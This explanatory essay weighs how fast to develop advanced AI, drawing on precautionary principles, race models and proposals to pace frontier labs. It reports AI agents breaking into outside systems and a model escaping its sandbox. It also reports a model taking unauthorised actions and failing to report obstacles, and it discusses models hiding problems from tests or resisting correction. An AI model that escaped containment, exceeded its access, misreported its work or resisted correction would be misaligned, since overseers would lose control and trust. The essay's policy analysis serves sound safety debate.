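These results depend heavily on the scenario. Many researchers think 75 per cent is far too high, though Gan finds that a lower figure, with the ceiling lowered to match, leaves the required productivity unchanged. The ceiling is also looser than it may sound, because it allows a risk of almost 5 per cent in a single month, which would add up to about 45 per cent over a year. Gan's plan is much safer than this because it approaches the ceiling only at the very end. He also assumes that the company obeys, that the rival stays on schedule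 and that the danger ends once the final system exists.

### Speed limits

Companies usually know more about their own systems than governments do, and they gain more from pushing ahead. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the best rule under those conditions. People can learn about a new technology by using it more widely or making it more powerful, but those steps can't be undone if it proves harmful. They can also learn by waiting, since some side effects appear only with time, but waiting postpones the benefits.

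The proposed solution is an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a company may scale up its technology in each period. The government revises the cap as evidence comes in. To set it, the government works out the path for scaling up that it would choose if it ran the company itself and knew only what it knows now. It makes that path the maximum, and the company may go more slowly.

If a company goes as fast as the limit allows, the public gets exactly what the government planned. Because the company is keener than the public to push ahead, if it goes more slowly, it is probably reacting to bad news that the government hasn't heard, and slowing down is then better for the public too. Either way, the public does at least as well as under the government's plan. No other rule can guarantee more, because the company might not know anything the government doesn't.

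Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, if the technology can have only a limited number of levels, this is the only rule that both offers the same guarantee and never gives a government reason to abandon it halfway. A tax on scale, by contrast, might discourage a company from using a technology that had turned out to be safe, and the government would then want to drop the tax.

Their argument also holds when delay gives safety research more time, as long as the government takes this into account when it plans the path. But the argument doesn't determine how fast that path should be. To work that out, the government still needs estimates of the danger and of how quickly safety work reduces it, and a decision about how much future generations count. It also needs a way to measure how far a company has scaled up, which is easier to do by counting the chips in a data centre than by testing the abilities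 of the system running on them.

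## The precautionary principle when building and not building both carry risk

Every model of how long to wait requires an estimate of the danger from AI, but estimates vary enormously. The precautionary principle, often summarized as "better safe than sorry", is a family of rules for making decisions when estimates are this unreliable. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains, much of the support for it comes from cases like asbestos, where governments waited for proof of harm until it was too late to prevent severe damage.

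### Weak, strong and catastrophe-only versions

The best-known version of the precautionary principle is also one of the weakest. In Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments agreed that where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Small island states had argued for this approach to climate change. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, told negotiators in 1991, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article, applies the same reasoning to AI. Under this version, a company can't justify developing AI at full speed merely by pointing out that nobody has proved it dangerous, but the principle doesn't settle whether to pace development or halt it.

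Strong versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to act. A group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners adopted one in 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The 2025 statement on superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, also puts the burden on those who want to build. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably, and strong public support.

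Courts have been reluctant to reverse the burden of proof on precautionary grounds. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the River Uruguay, the International Court of Justice decided that a precautionary approach does not automatically reverse it. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that AI developers should nonetheless have to prove their systems are safe, because they hold most of the information about them. That requirement would also give developers a good reason to look for problems. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) asks developers to show that the risks are "manageable", a much lower standard than scientific consensus.

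Other versions of the principle cover only catastrophes. Lauren Hartzell-Nichols's version has eight conditions, which specify what counts as a catastrophe, how much people must know about the threat and which precautions are appropriate. Martin Peterson formulated a simpler rule in 2003, which excludes any option that has some chance, however small, of an outcome below a set level. If extinction is below that level, the rule excludes developing AI at full speed. It leaves no other option either, because a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could still kill everyone if development were paced or halted.

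### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that strong versions of the principle forbid "all courses of action, including inaction", because each carries some risk. For example, long drug trials protect patients from side effects, but some people die waiting for the drug. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal.

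In his arsenic example, a stricter American limit on arsenic in drinking water would have cost more than $200 million a year and might have saved anywhere from five to more than 100 lives a year. Some researchers think spending on regulation also causes deaths, perhaps one for every $7.25 million, because it makes people poorer. By that estimate, which others dispute, the stricter limit could have caused about 28 deaths a year, so a strong version of the precautionary principle would forbid both the old limit and the new one.

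AI presents the same problem on a larger scale. Baum (2014) calls it the "great downside dilemma", in which people can either use a technology that might destroy civilisation or live with the problems it might have ended. People who fear AI can demand proof that it is safe, and people who fear warming or disease can equally demand proof that doing without it is safe, but nobody can supply either proof.

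Sunstein thinks people overlook such conflicts because they concentrate on one danger at a time and fear new dangers more than familiar ones. Both sides of the AI debate tend to concentrate on a single danger. Some company leaders talk about batteries and cures and hardly mention extinction, while some campaigners do the reverse.

In *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, Sachs replies that shifting the burden of proof does not require zero risk or ignore trade-offs. Drug makers, for example, have to show that a drug's benefits outweigh its side effects, and regulators still approve many drugs with side effects.

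Other defenders point out that most versions apply only to serious threats, and that the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. They are unequal in the climate part of this argument, where the 0.18 °C of warming that a ten-year delay might add is a much smaller danger than a 5 per cent chance of permanent catastrophe, the AI researchers' median estimate. But limiting the principle to serious threats doesn't help when both dangers are serious, as they may be if the delay also postpones protection against engineered pandemics.

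### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a much narrower principle in 2006. He imagines a choice between two options. With the first, you either win $100 or get shot, and with the second, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, you should take the second. This follows the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

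Maximin is a poor rule for everyday life, since it would stop anyone crossing a road to reach a better shop. In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls it "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general. Gardiner therefore uses it only under certain conditions, most of which he takes from the political philosopher John Rawls.

| Condition | Climate change | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities are unreliable | Partly met: scientists have a range for warming per tonne, but no good odds for the worst outcomes | Met: estimates of extinction differ by a factor of several hundred |
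| The worst case is unacceptable | Met | Met |
| The threat is credible | Met | Met, though some researchers call the chance minuscule |
| Little is lost by caution | Roughly met where clean technology is cheap | Depends on how long the caution lasts |

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but biological warfare is now a real risk.

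The last condition causes the most trouble. Gardiner thought climate change met it because the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein's later article, *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, disagrees, predicting higher energy prices and more poverty if countries did everything they could. The fall in the price of solar power has since strengthened Gardiner's case. Sunstein also warns that eliminating the worst cases for AI would sacrifice "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* answers that AI tools could still help with the most pressing problems. That is right about storm forecasts and contrails, but less convincing about inventions that might need general AI.

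Building superintelligence at full speed does badly by Gardiner's conditions. Its advantage over pacing is that people get the benefits some years sooner, but its worst case is extinction. A permanent halt also does badly, because giving up all the benefits of superintelligence is a large loss.

Maximin can't select pacing, even though pacing makes a catastrophe less likely, because maximin takes no account of likelihood. Developers who pace their work still launch a superintelligence eventually, so the worst case is the same as at full speed. Only a halt removes that worst case, and humanity could still die out in other ways. Gardiner's principle, strictly applied, therefore recommends none of the three options.

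A less strict approach gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring their probability. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends this as a better basis for precaution than not knowing the odds. The approach favours building AI more slowly over building it at full speed if safety work lowers the risk enough. But it requires a rough estimate of the risk, which Gardiner's principle was meant to avoid.

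Maximin isn't the only cautious rule, and wanting to be cautious doesn't settle which one to use. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the option that could leave you least far short of the best outcome you might have had. The two rules can give opposite answers. Bostrom's figures, for example, are 40 more years of life without superintelligence, 1,400 with a safe one and none with a deadly one. Maximin favours never building it, because 40 years is better than none. Minimax regret favours building it, because people could lose 1,360 years by never building it but only 40 by building it. Counting future generations could reverse the minimax regret result.

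### Steel's test

Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), thinks Gardiner's conditions make the principle nearly trivial, because almost any sensible rule would recommend a precaution that required little sacrifice and was sure to prevent a catastrophe. His own version starts with the Rio Declaration's idea that uncertainty is no reason for inaction. People then specify the harm they want to prevent, how much evidence of it they require, and the precaution they will take.

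Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate. It must be consistent, meaning that the rule that justifies it doesn't also forbid it because of the harm it might do. People should then choose the cheapest of the consistent precautions.

A precautionary rule for AI could be that if a course of action has at least a 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, we should act to bring that chance below 1 per cent. The 1 per cent threshold is only an illustration.

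Building at full speed would exceed the rule's 1 per cent limit if the researchers' median estimate of 5 per cent is about right. A ten-year delay would prolong the world's exposure to other existential risks. On Ord's estimates, those risks total about 0.07 per cent a year, or 0.7 per cent over the ten years, which is within the limit. A halt would reach the limit after about 14 years.

That calculation is unfavourable to a halt because it assumes that a superintelligence would otherwise have arrived immediately and removed all the other risks. Supporters of a halt would reply that no safe superintelligence will be available by then. For the ten-year delay to bring the risk from 5 per cent to 1, safety work would have to remove about 15 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If it can, pacing is consistent and less harmful than a halt, so it is the better option under Steel's test. Otherwise,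 pacing doesn't meet the target, and the choice is between a long halt and accepting more risk.

The result also depends on which harm people choose to prevent. Suppose the rule covered any course of action that might lead to millions of deaths. If a ten-year delay held up medicine that would have prevented even 1% of the world's deaths during that time, it would lead to about 6 million deaths. The rule would then forbid both the delay and full-speed development, which is the problem Sunstein described.

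Steel's idea of consistency rules out two arguments for building superintelligence. The first is that a country should race to build it as a precaution against a hostile rival building it first. Steel's example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, which a precautionary principle can't justify if every version of the principle that recommends invading also recommends against invading. Racing could likewise cause the catastrophe it is meant to prevent. The second argument is that climate change is so dangerous that the precautionary principle requires people to build superintelligence. But a rule strict enough to require action on a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from climate change would also forbid a remedy with a 1 in 20 chance of killing everyone.

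### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Because people can end a delay but can't undo extinction, waiting has what economists call option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until you know more.

Suppose a successful launch is worth 100 units, a disaster costs 500, and there is a 10 per cent chance that the system is deadly. Launching now is worth 40 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500). Now suppose people wait ten years, which reduces the value of success to 95. The value of waiting depends on whether they learn to recognise a deadly system in that time.

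| Share of deadly systems that people can recognise after ten years | Average value of waiting |
|---|---|
| All | 85.5 |
| Half | 60.5 |
| None | 35.5 |

Waiting is worse than launching now if people learn nothing in the meantime. But in this example, even a test that caught only one deadly system in ten, without raising false alarms about safe ones, would be just enough to justify the wait. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) mentions earlier work that treats building general AI as an irreversible investment by a single decision-maker. But a company that waits while its rivals continue building may lose the option it was trying to keep.

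Some losses during a delay are practically permanent too, including most of the extra warming, dead coral reefs and the deaths of people waiting for a treatment. Unlike extinction, these losses leave humanity able to make later choices, but that doesn't make them less serious for the people who suffer them.

Delays can also be hard to end. One of Sunstein's examples is golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A, which scientists announced in 2000. In 2021, the Philippines became the first country to approve it for commercial planting, but a court there revoked the approval in 2024.

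*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* contrasts AI with slow-moving dangers such as climate change, which allow some trial and error. If a solar subsidy fails, a government can try another, but people might get only one chance to keep control of a superintelligence. The contrast is weaker if people lose influence to AI gradually, because they would have time to notice the mistake, though perhaps less power to correct it.

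### A ceiling of 0.001 per cent

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) argue that AI's benefits could justify its risks only if the risks were negligible, because "extinction is forever". They conclude that developers should work slowly until the existential risk is, for example, below 0.001 per cent per century. To people who say that humanity loses a galaxy with every year of delay, they reply that it could lose the whole cosmos if it went extinct.

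Their number equals 1 in 100,000. Ord's estimate for climate change is 100 times higher, the AI researchers' median is 5,000 times higher, and even the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is 120 times higher.

Meeting the 0.001 per cent ceiling could take most of a century. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent today and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, it would take about 90 years. In that time, on Ord's estimates, the world would run about a 6 per cent risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes, or roughly 0.001 per cent every five days. If a safe superintelligence would remove most of that danger, waiting to remove the last few thousandths of a per cent of AI risk would make humanity less safe. This doesn't justify building at full speed, because the first few percentage points of AI risk are still well worth removing.

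Checking that the risk is below the ceiling would be harder still. To be 95 per cent confident that something fails less than once in 100,000 trials, you need about 300,000 trials without a failure, and here each trial would be a century with superintelligence. Surveys can't replace the trials, because the answers depend on how the question is asked. In the survey by Karger and his colleagues, the public's typical answer was far above the ceiling when people were asked for a percentage and far below it when they were asked for odds.

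Aircraft engineers establish very small risks without waiting for crashes by combining the failure rates of separate parts. Three independent safeguards that each fail once in 50 times would fail together once in 125,000 times, which would meet the ceiling. But if there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that something defeated all three at once, such as an AI system learning to recognise tests, the true risk would be at least 1 in 1,000. Nobody yet knows how to rule out such a shared failure for a system cleverer than its testers.

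The ceiling therefore works better as an aim than as a condition for release. Developers can still test for particular dangers, such as whether a system will help someone design a virus or will tamper with the records of its own actions. Failing such a test is a good reason not to release the system, even though passing any number of tests could not show that the risk is below 1 in 100,000.

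## How building AI with safety work alongside is meant to operate

When a system fails a safety test, its developer needs time to find out why, and rivals may use that time to pull ahead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published two essays in 2026 on how the industry could slow down together without stopping.

### Why 2026 and not 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone in a serious way. He writes that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can do both, so researchers can learn from them.

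Two developments persuaded Amodei that the industry is now moving too fast. The first is that AI has begun to do much of the work of building AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thinks this has sharply accelerated progress since about the summer of 2026. As one measure of the change, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. The second is July's incident, in which OpenAI's test agents broke into another company's systems. Amodei fears that more capable agents with similar faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months.

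Amodei's argument resembles Bostrom's "swift to harbor, slow to berth", since both men expect safety work to achieve most when there is an advanced system to study. The argument is good for laboratory research but weaker for politics, because the laws and treaties Amodei now wants take years to negotiate, and governments could have used a pause in 2023 to start.

Dario Amodei believes that even one or two extra years before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, lists the four kinds of work he would use that time for. Companies would improve everyday operations, such as monitoring agents and correcting faulty training data. They would train models to behave better, and study what happens inside them, a field called interpretability. They would also build more tests, because more capable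 models get better at appearing aligned while hiding problems.

The September essay proposes three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting access, much like that of its own employees.
2. Companies and governments in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, and find ways to check that everyone complies.

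A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic promised to do so. The second step requires help from governments, partly because competition law may forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop their products. According to Ball, Amodei wants a narrow exemption from that law.

### Five rules for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines an American law based on the plan. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

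| Rule | What it would require | What happens already |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Companies assess each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents | California, New York and Illinois have laws on transparency |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed organisations test each model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use | Companies have promised to hire outside auditors |
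| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders inside each company check that its safety practices work as described | Anthropic and OpenAI have invited some in |
| Speed limit | A much more capable model may not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days | Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait |
| Pacing | Models above certain levels of ability need matching improvements in safety and security | Companies decide for themselves |

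The first two rules are modelled on aviation regulation. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares advanced AI to aeroplanes, which a regulator must approve before they carry passengers. Anthropic previously asked mainly for transparency, because he thought a law written too early might require the wrong tests. He now thinks the main dangers are clear enough to name: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that would accelerate the other three.

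The November version moves the checks earlier. Testing a model before release protects customers, but it doesn't prevent harm while the developer is still training the model or using it in-house. OpenAI's agents, for example, caused damage during internal tests in July.

Amodei expects regulators to be too slow to approve the things AI helps to invent, such as drugs, materials and energy technology. If governments approved new power lines and geothermal wells faster, developing AI more slowly would do less to delay progress on climate change.

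The fourth rule, on AI-driven research, requires distinguishing ordinary help from the kind of self-improvement Amodei considers dangerous. Anthropic has used its models for years to filter data and speed up calculations on its chips. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, with no person involved or able to follow the process. A waiting period avoids having to classify every task. It gives evaluators two or three months to examine a new model before it influences the next one, and a government agency could extend the wait.

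The fifth rule is the hardest to apply because someone has to judge whether safety has kept up with ability. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasts Gan used in his model of a risk ceiling, prefers to cap the computing power companies may use for AI research, which is easier to check. But a fixed cap restricts a company whose safety work is going well as much as one whose safety work is failing.

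### How much time the rules would gain

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long each measure would delay advanced AI. If every improved model had to wait 60 to 90 days before helping with research, starting in January 2027, the full automation of AI research would come about two months later, and AI that can do nearly all office work would come three and a half to five months later. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are the middle values of very wide ranges.

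The wait gains a few months at most, presumably because researchers can keep using the previous model. That is well short of the year or two Amodei had in mind. The rest would have to come from a longer wait or the fifth rule.

All these delays would add little warming. Even in the extreme case where advanced AI would end all CO2 emissions, a five-month delay would add less than 0.01 °C, and a two-year delay about 0.04 °C. People concerned mainly with slow-moving risks therefore have little reason to oppose delays of this length, though people waiting for a medicine might.

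### What companies have tried

OpenAI has paused training twice. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company slowed its most advanced training in August and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. This pause lasted two weeks and covered some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI announced the second pause in late September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and ended it on 1 October.

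OpenAI described the results in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Its frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models keep testing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A company can make these useful changes in days, but learning why a model tries to get round restrictions takes longer, and the August pause did not prevent the trouble in September.

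OpenAI also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September. The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks but also more likely to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. The company reported that this version took fewer improper actions in simulated office work than GPT-6 Astra, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work. The episode shows that a company will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks, and that the extra work can fix part of the problem.

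Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest, to better protect it from theft and improve its alignment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, adds that more than 100 technical staff are moving to safety and security work, joining dozens who moved earlier. Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in such a close race. In Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that figure is slightly too low. The effect is shorter than the delay because research continues while the training run waits.

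Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't slow the company's own research, and it keeps the newest models from outside scientists, including any who work on batteries or climate modeling. The 14-day wait, by contrast, limits what Anthropic may do with a new model, and Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that safety researchers can use the model from the first day.

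### Evaluators with desks and badges

Six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, began working inside Anthropic in October, with access like that of employees. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised within hours of Amodei's first essay to copy the idea (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other groups, each with a defined scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the groups to delay publication.

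Outsiders can notice things that companies leave out. Amodei says Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but concedes that its own staff choose what goes into them. METR investigated OpenAI's July incident, and Amodei relied on its findings in his essay. It is too soon to know whether evaluators who work inside a company will find more, or whether the company would change its plans in response.

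Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, expects the evaluators to be either outmatched or captured. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but Karpf points out that bank supervisors have the government behind them and can impose heavy fines. Anthropic advertises junior jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator with the same skills who earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. Matching that salary would require money from people with a stake in the company. Karpf thinks the likelier precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

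When Karpf wrote in September, he could fairly say that Amodei was asking people to trust the industry. By November Amodei had written that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because one company's defection is enough to endanger the public. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm even if they obey the new law, and states to be free to pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz, a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with him on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). Amodei's positions answer much of Karpf's objection on paper, but so far evaluators are at Anthropic only because the company invited them.

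Anthropic's record gives people a reason to want something firmer. In February 2026 it dropped its earlier commitments to pause on its own. On 18 November a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", partly because of that decision and partly because it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. Over 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Less than two weeks later the company delayed its next model, and its shares rose by about 7 per cent on the news. Investors evidently did not think caution would cost the company much, at least on this scale.

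The federal government has also relied on promises so far. On 29 September, President Trump and the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines will show whether companies keep dated promises, but auditing a company's controls won't necessarily slow it down.

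An AI law may take some time. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass, but Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may now cooperate (both quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

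### The case for a halt

Supporters of a halt dispute that researchers can learn what they need from today's models. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers train a network until its behaviour scores well, without writing its goals directly, so the goals behind that behaviour may differ from the ones they wanted. People can notice this mistake in a weak system and try again, but a superintelligence could resist correction, leaving them no second chance. On this view, years of testing systems too weak to escape would teach researchers little about one that could. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the race to superintelligence and monitor large collections of AI chips.

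Others reach a similar conclusion without being sure of disaster. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for scientific consensus and public support before superintelligence is developed. Its signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Steve Bannon and Prince Harry. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill in Congress proposing a halt.

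Olle Häggström, the mathematician who objected to Bostrom's case for haste, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. In his view, Amodei proposes to drive more slowly when the sensible thing is to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström calculates that if six more generations of models would take the world past the point of no return, the 14-day wait would gain 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop even if nobody else does, because a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that.

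Amodei replies that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He thinks authoritarian states would build the technology first and that people would lose its benefits. He also thinks careful developers can make the risk very small, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise would be more credible if the company had not withdrawn its earlier commitments to pause.

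Lifland proposes a version of the halt with a fallback in case it fails. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. He believes making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. Someone who agrees has good reason to prefer his plan to Amodei's, because a few months of waiting would achieve little.

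Slow-moving risks also start to matter if a halt is long. A wait of a few months would add a trivial amount of warming, but thirty years without advanced AI would add about 0.5 °C, on the same extreme assumption about emissions. The real figure would be smaller, but it would still not be trivial.

### If rivals will not wait

The usual argument for speed is that a careful developer only hands the lead to a careless one. Trump used a version of it in September, when he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without starting the wider discussion that is missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*).

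In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model this problem as a race between several developers to build the first powerful AI. Each developer has a level of ability, set by luck and talent, and chooses how many precautions to take, from none (0) to every possible one (1). Precautions slow a developer down. The chance that the winning system is safe equals the winner's level of precaution. If the system isn't safe, everyone loses everything.

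The developers' choices depend on their hostility. At 0, a developer is as happy for a rival to succeed safely as to succeed itself. At 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe. Suppose nobody knows anyone's ability, and the gap between the most and the least able developer can be as large as the delay from taking every precaution. Each then chooses

level of precaution = 1 ÷ (number of developers × hostility)

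up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting chance of catastrophe.

| Number of developers | Hostility 0.5 | Hostility 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 50% |
| 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 5 | 60% | 80% |

No developer in the model wants a catastrophe, but each cuts corners because the others might win, and having more rivals or more hostility makes this worse. With two developers, an agreement that reduced hostility from 1 to 0.5 would eliminate the danger, which is a strong argument for Amodei's second and third steps.

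The same equations show that a careful developer acting alone can reduce the risk much more if its rival believes it is being careful. Suppose two fully hostile rivals face a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe, and one decides to take every precaution. If the other doesn't know or doesn't believe this, the careful developer wins only one race in eight, and the risk falls only to 44 per cent. If the other does believe it, the rival has less need to hurry. The rival's best level of precaution rises from 0.5 to about 0.8, and the risk falls to 12 per cent. The careful developer also benefits, winning safely a third of the time instead of a quarter.

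Rivals need to be able to check a company's promise of caution, which may be the best reason to have outside evaluators inside companies. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger can increase when developers know more about one another's abilities, so evaluators' reports on a company's precautions should help more than reports on its progress.

The model gives less support to Anthropic's founding idea. If a third developer that takes every precaution joins two fully hostile ones, it wins about 4 per cent of the time and the risk stays at about 50 per cent, whereas a third developer that raced like the others would raise the risk to 67 per cent. To lower the risk, a careful newcomer has to change how the others behave. Amodei says Anthropic does this through what he calls a race to the top. For example, he asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down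 which safety practice attracted them, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. Mowshowitz answers that Anthropic also pulls its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence, and that it could set a good example from second place.

A developer that knows how far ahead it is can use that time for precautions without being overtaken. But Amodei thinks the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another, with China less than a year behind. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the anonymous critic CA23 (2026) thinks Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control and then use up its lead on alignment research. The critic expects that lead to be less than a month.

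Amodei would lengthen the American lead by restricting China's access to chips, blocking its use of data centres abroad and protecting models from theft. These measures could give American companies more time for safety work, if they used it for that. They could also make the agreement in his third step harder to reach and increase China's hostility, which in the model makes everyone more reckless.

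Real races differ from this one, so the percentages are only illustrations. A safe winner might not be able to stop a careless company that finishes a month later, and precautions that make a product more reliable may help a company win. But the model does undermine the simple case for speed. Rivals will not wait, which is a reason to seek an agreement that everyone can check as well as a reason to hurry.

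### Could safety work make things worse?

A more surprising objection is that safety work could increase the number of deaths. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is about four feet up and asks for chalk to improve her grip. Chalk is a safety device, but it would let her climb high enough for the fall to kill her, so it would be kinder to refuse.

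They apply the same reasoning to AI in four premises. A safety failure, meaning an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen at some point. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the result is likely to be. Safety work is likely to make AI more powerful when it first fails. And people should not do things they expect to make matters worse.

Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that safety work will improve faster than the danger grows and so prevent failure indefinitely. Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. Improving safety also takes more precision as it nears perfection, a precision that causing damage doesn't require. Finally, if AI itself strengthens the safeguards, its power to protect and its power to harm may stay roughly equal, and the safeguards would fail if the power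 to harm got ahead even once.

A hypothetical example shows when they are right. Suppose AI passes through five stages of power. A failure at the first stage kills 10,000 people, and a failure at each later stage kills ten times as many as the last, reaching 100 million at the fifth.

| Chance of failure at each stage | Expected deaths if the first failure ends development | Expected deaths if development continues regardless |
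|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 million | 56 million |
| 20% | 9.4 million | 22 million |
| 10% | 7.4 million | 11 million |
| 1% | 1.1 million | 1.1 million |

In the middle column, safety work that cuts the chance of failure from 50 to 10 per cent nearly doubles the expected deaths, because AI is more likely to reach the deadliest stages. The chance of failure has to fall to about 4 per cent before expected deaths are lower than they were at 50 per cent. So mediocre safety work is the most dangerous kind, and their conclusion can hold even when failure is not certain.

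In the last column, where people carry on after a disaster, every improvement in safety saves lives. The argument therefore depends on whether an early failure would stop people from building more powerful systems. Cappelen and colleagues consider the related idea that people might learn from failures, and reply that the reasoning about one climb applies to each later climb. But if the climber will climb again whatever happens, refusing the chalk adds an early fall without preventing the later ones.

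History suggests that disasters slow a technology more often than they end it. Italy closed its nuclear power stations after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, while France and Japan kept building theirs. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 killed nobody and led to pauses of two weeks or less.

The argument also doesn't support building AI at full speed. If a fall is certain, the climber should stop climbing, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some research and restrictions on hardware among the policies that might follow. Pacing falls somewhere between the chalk and a ban. Alignment work acts like chalk if it only gets the next model approved sooner. A waiting period delays the next model while someone checks its safety, and a rule that lets the government block a model can stop its release if the check finds it unsafe.
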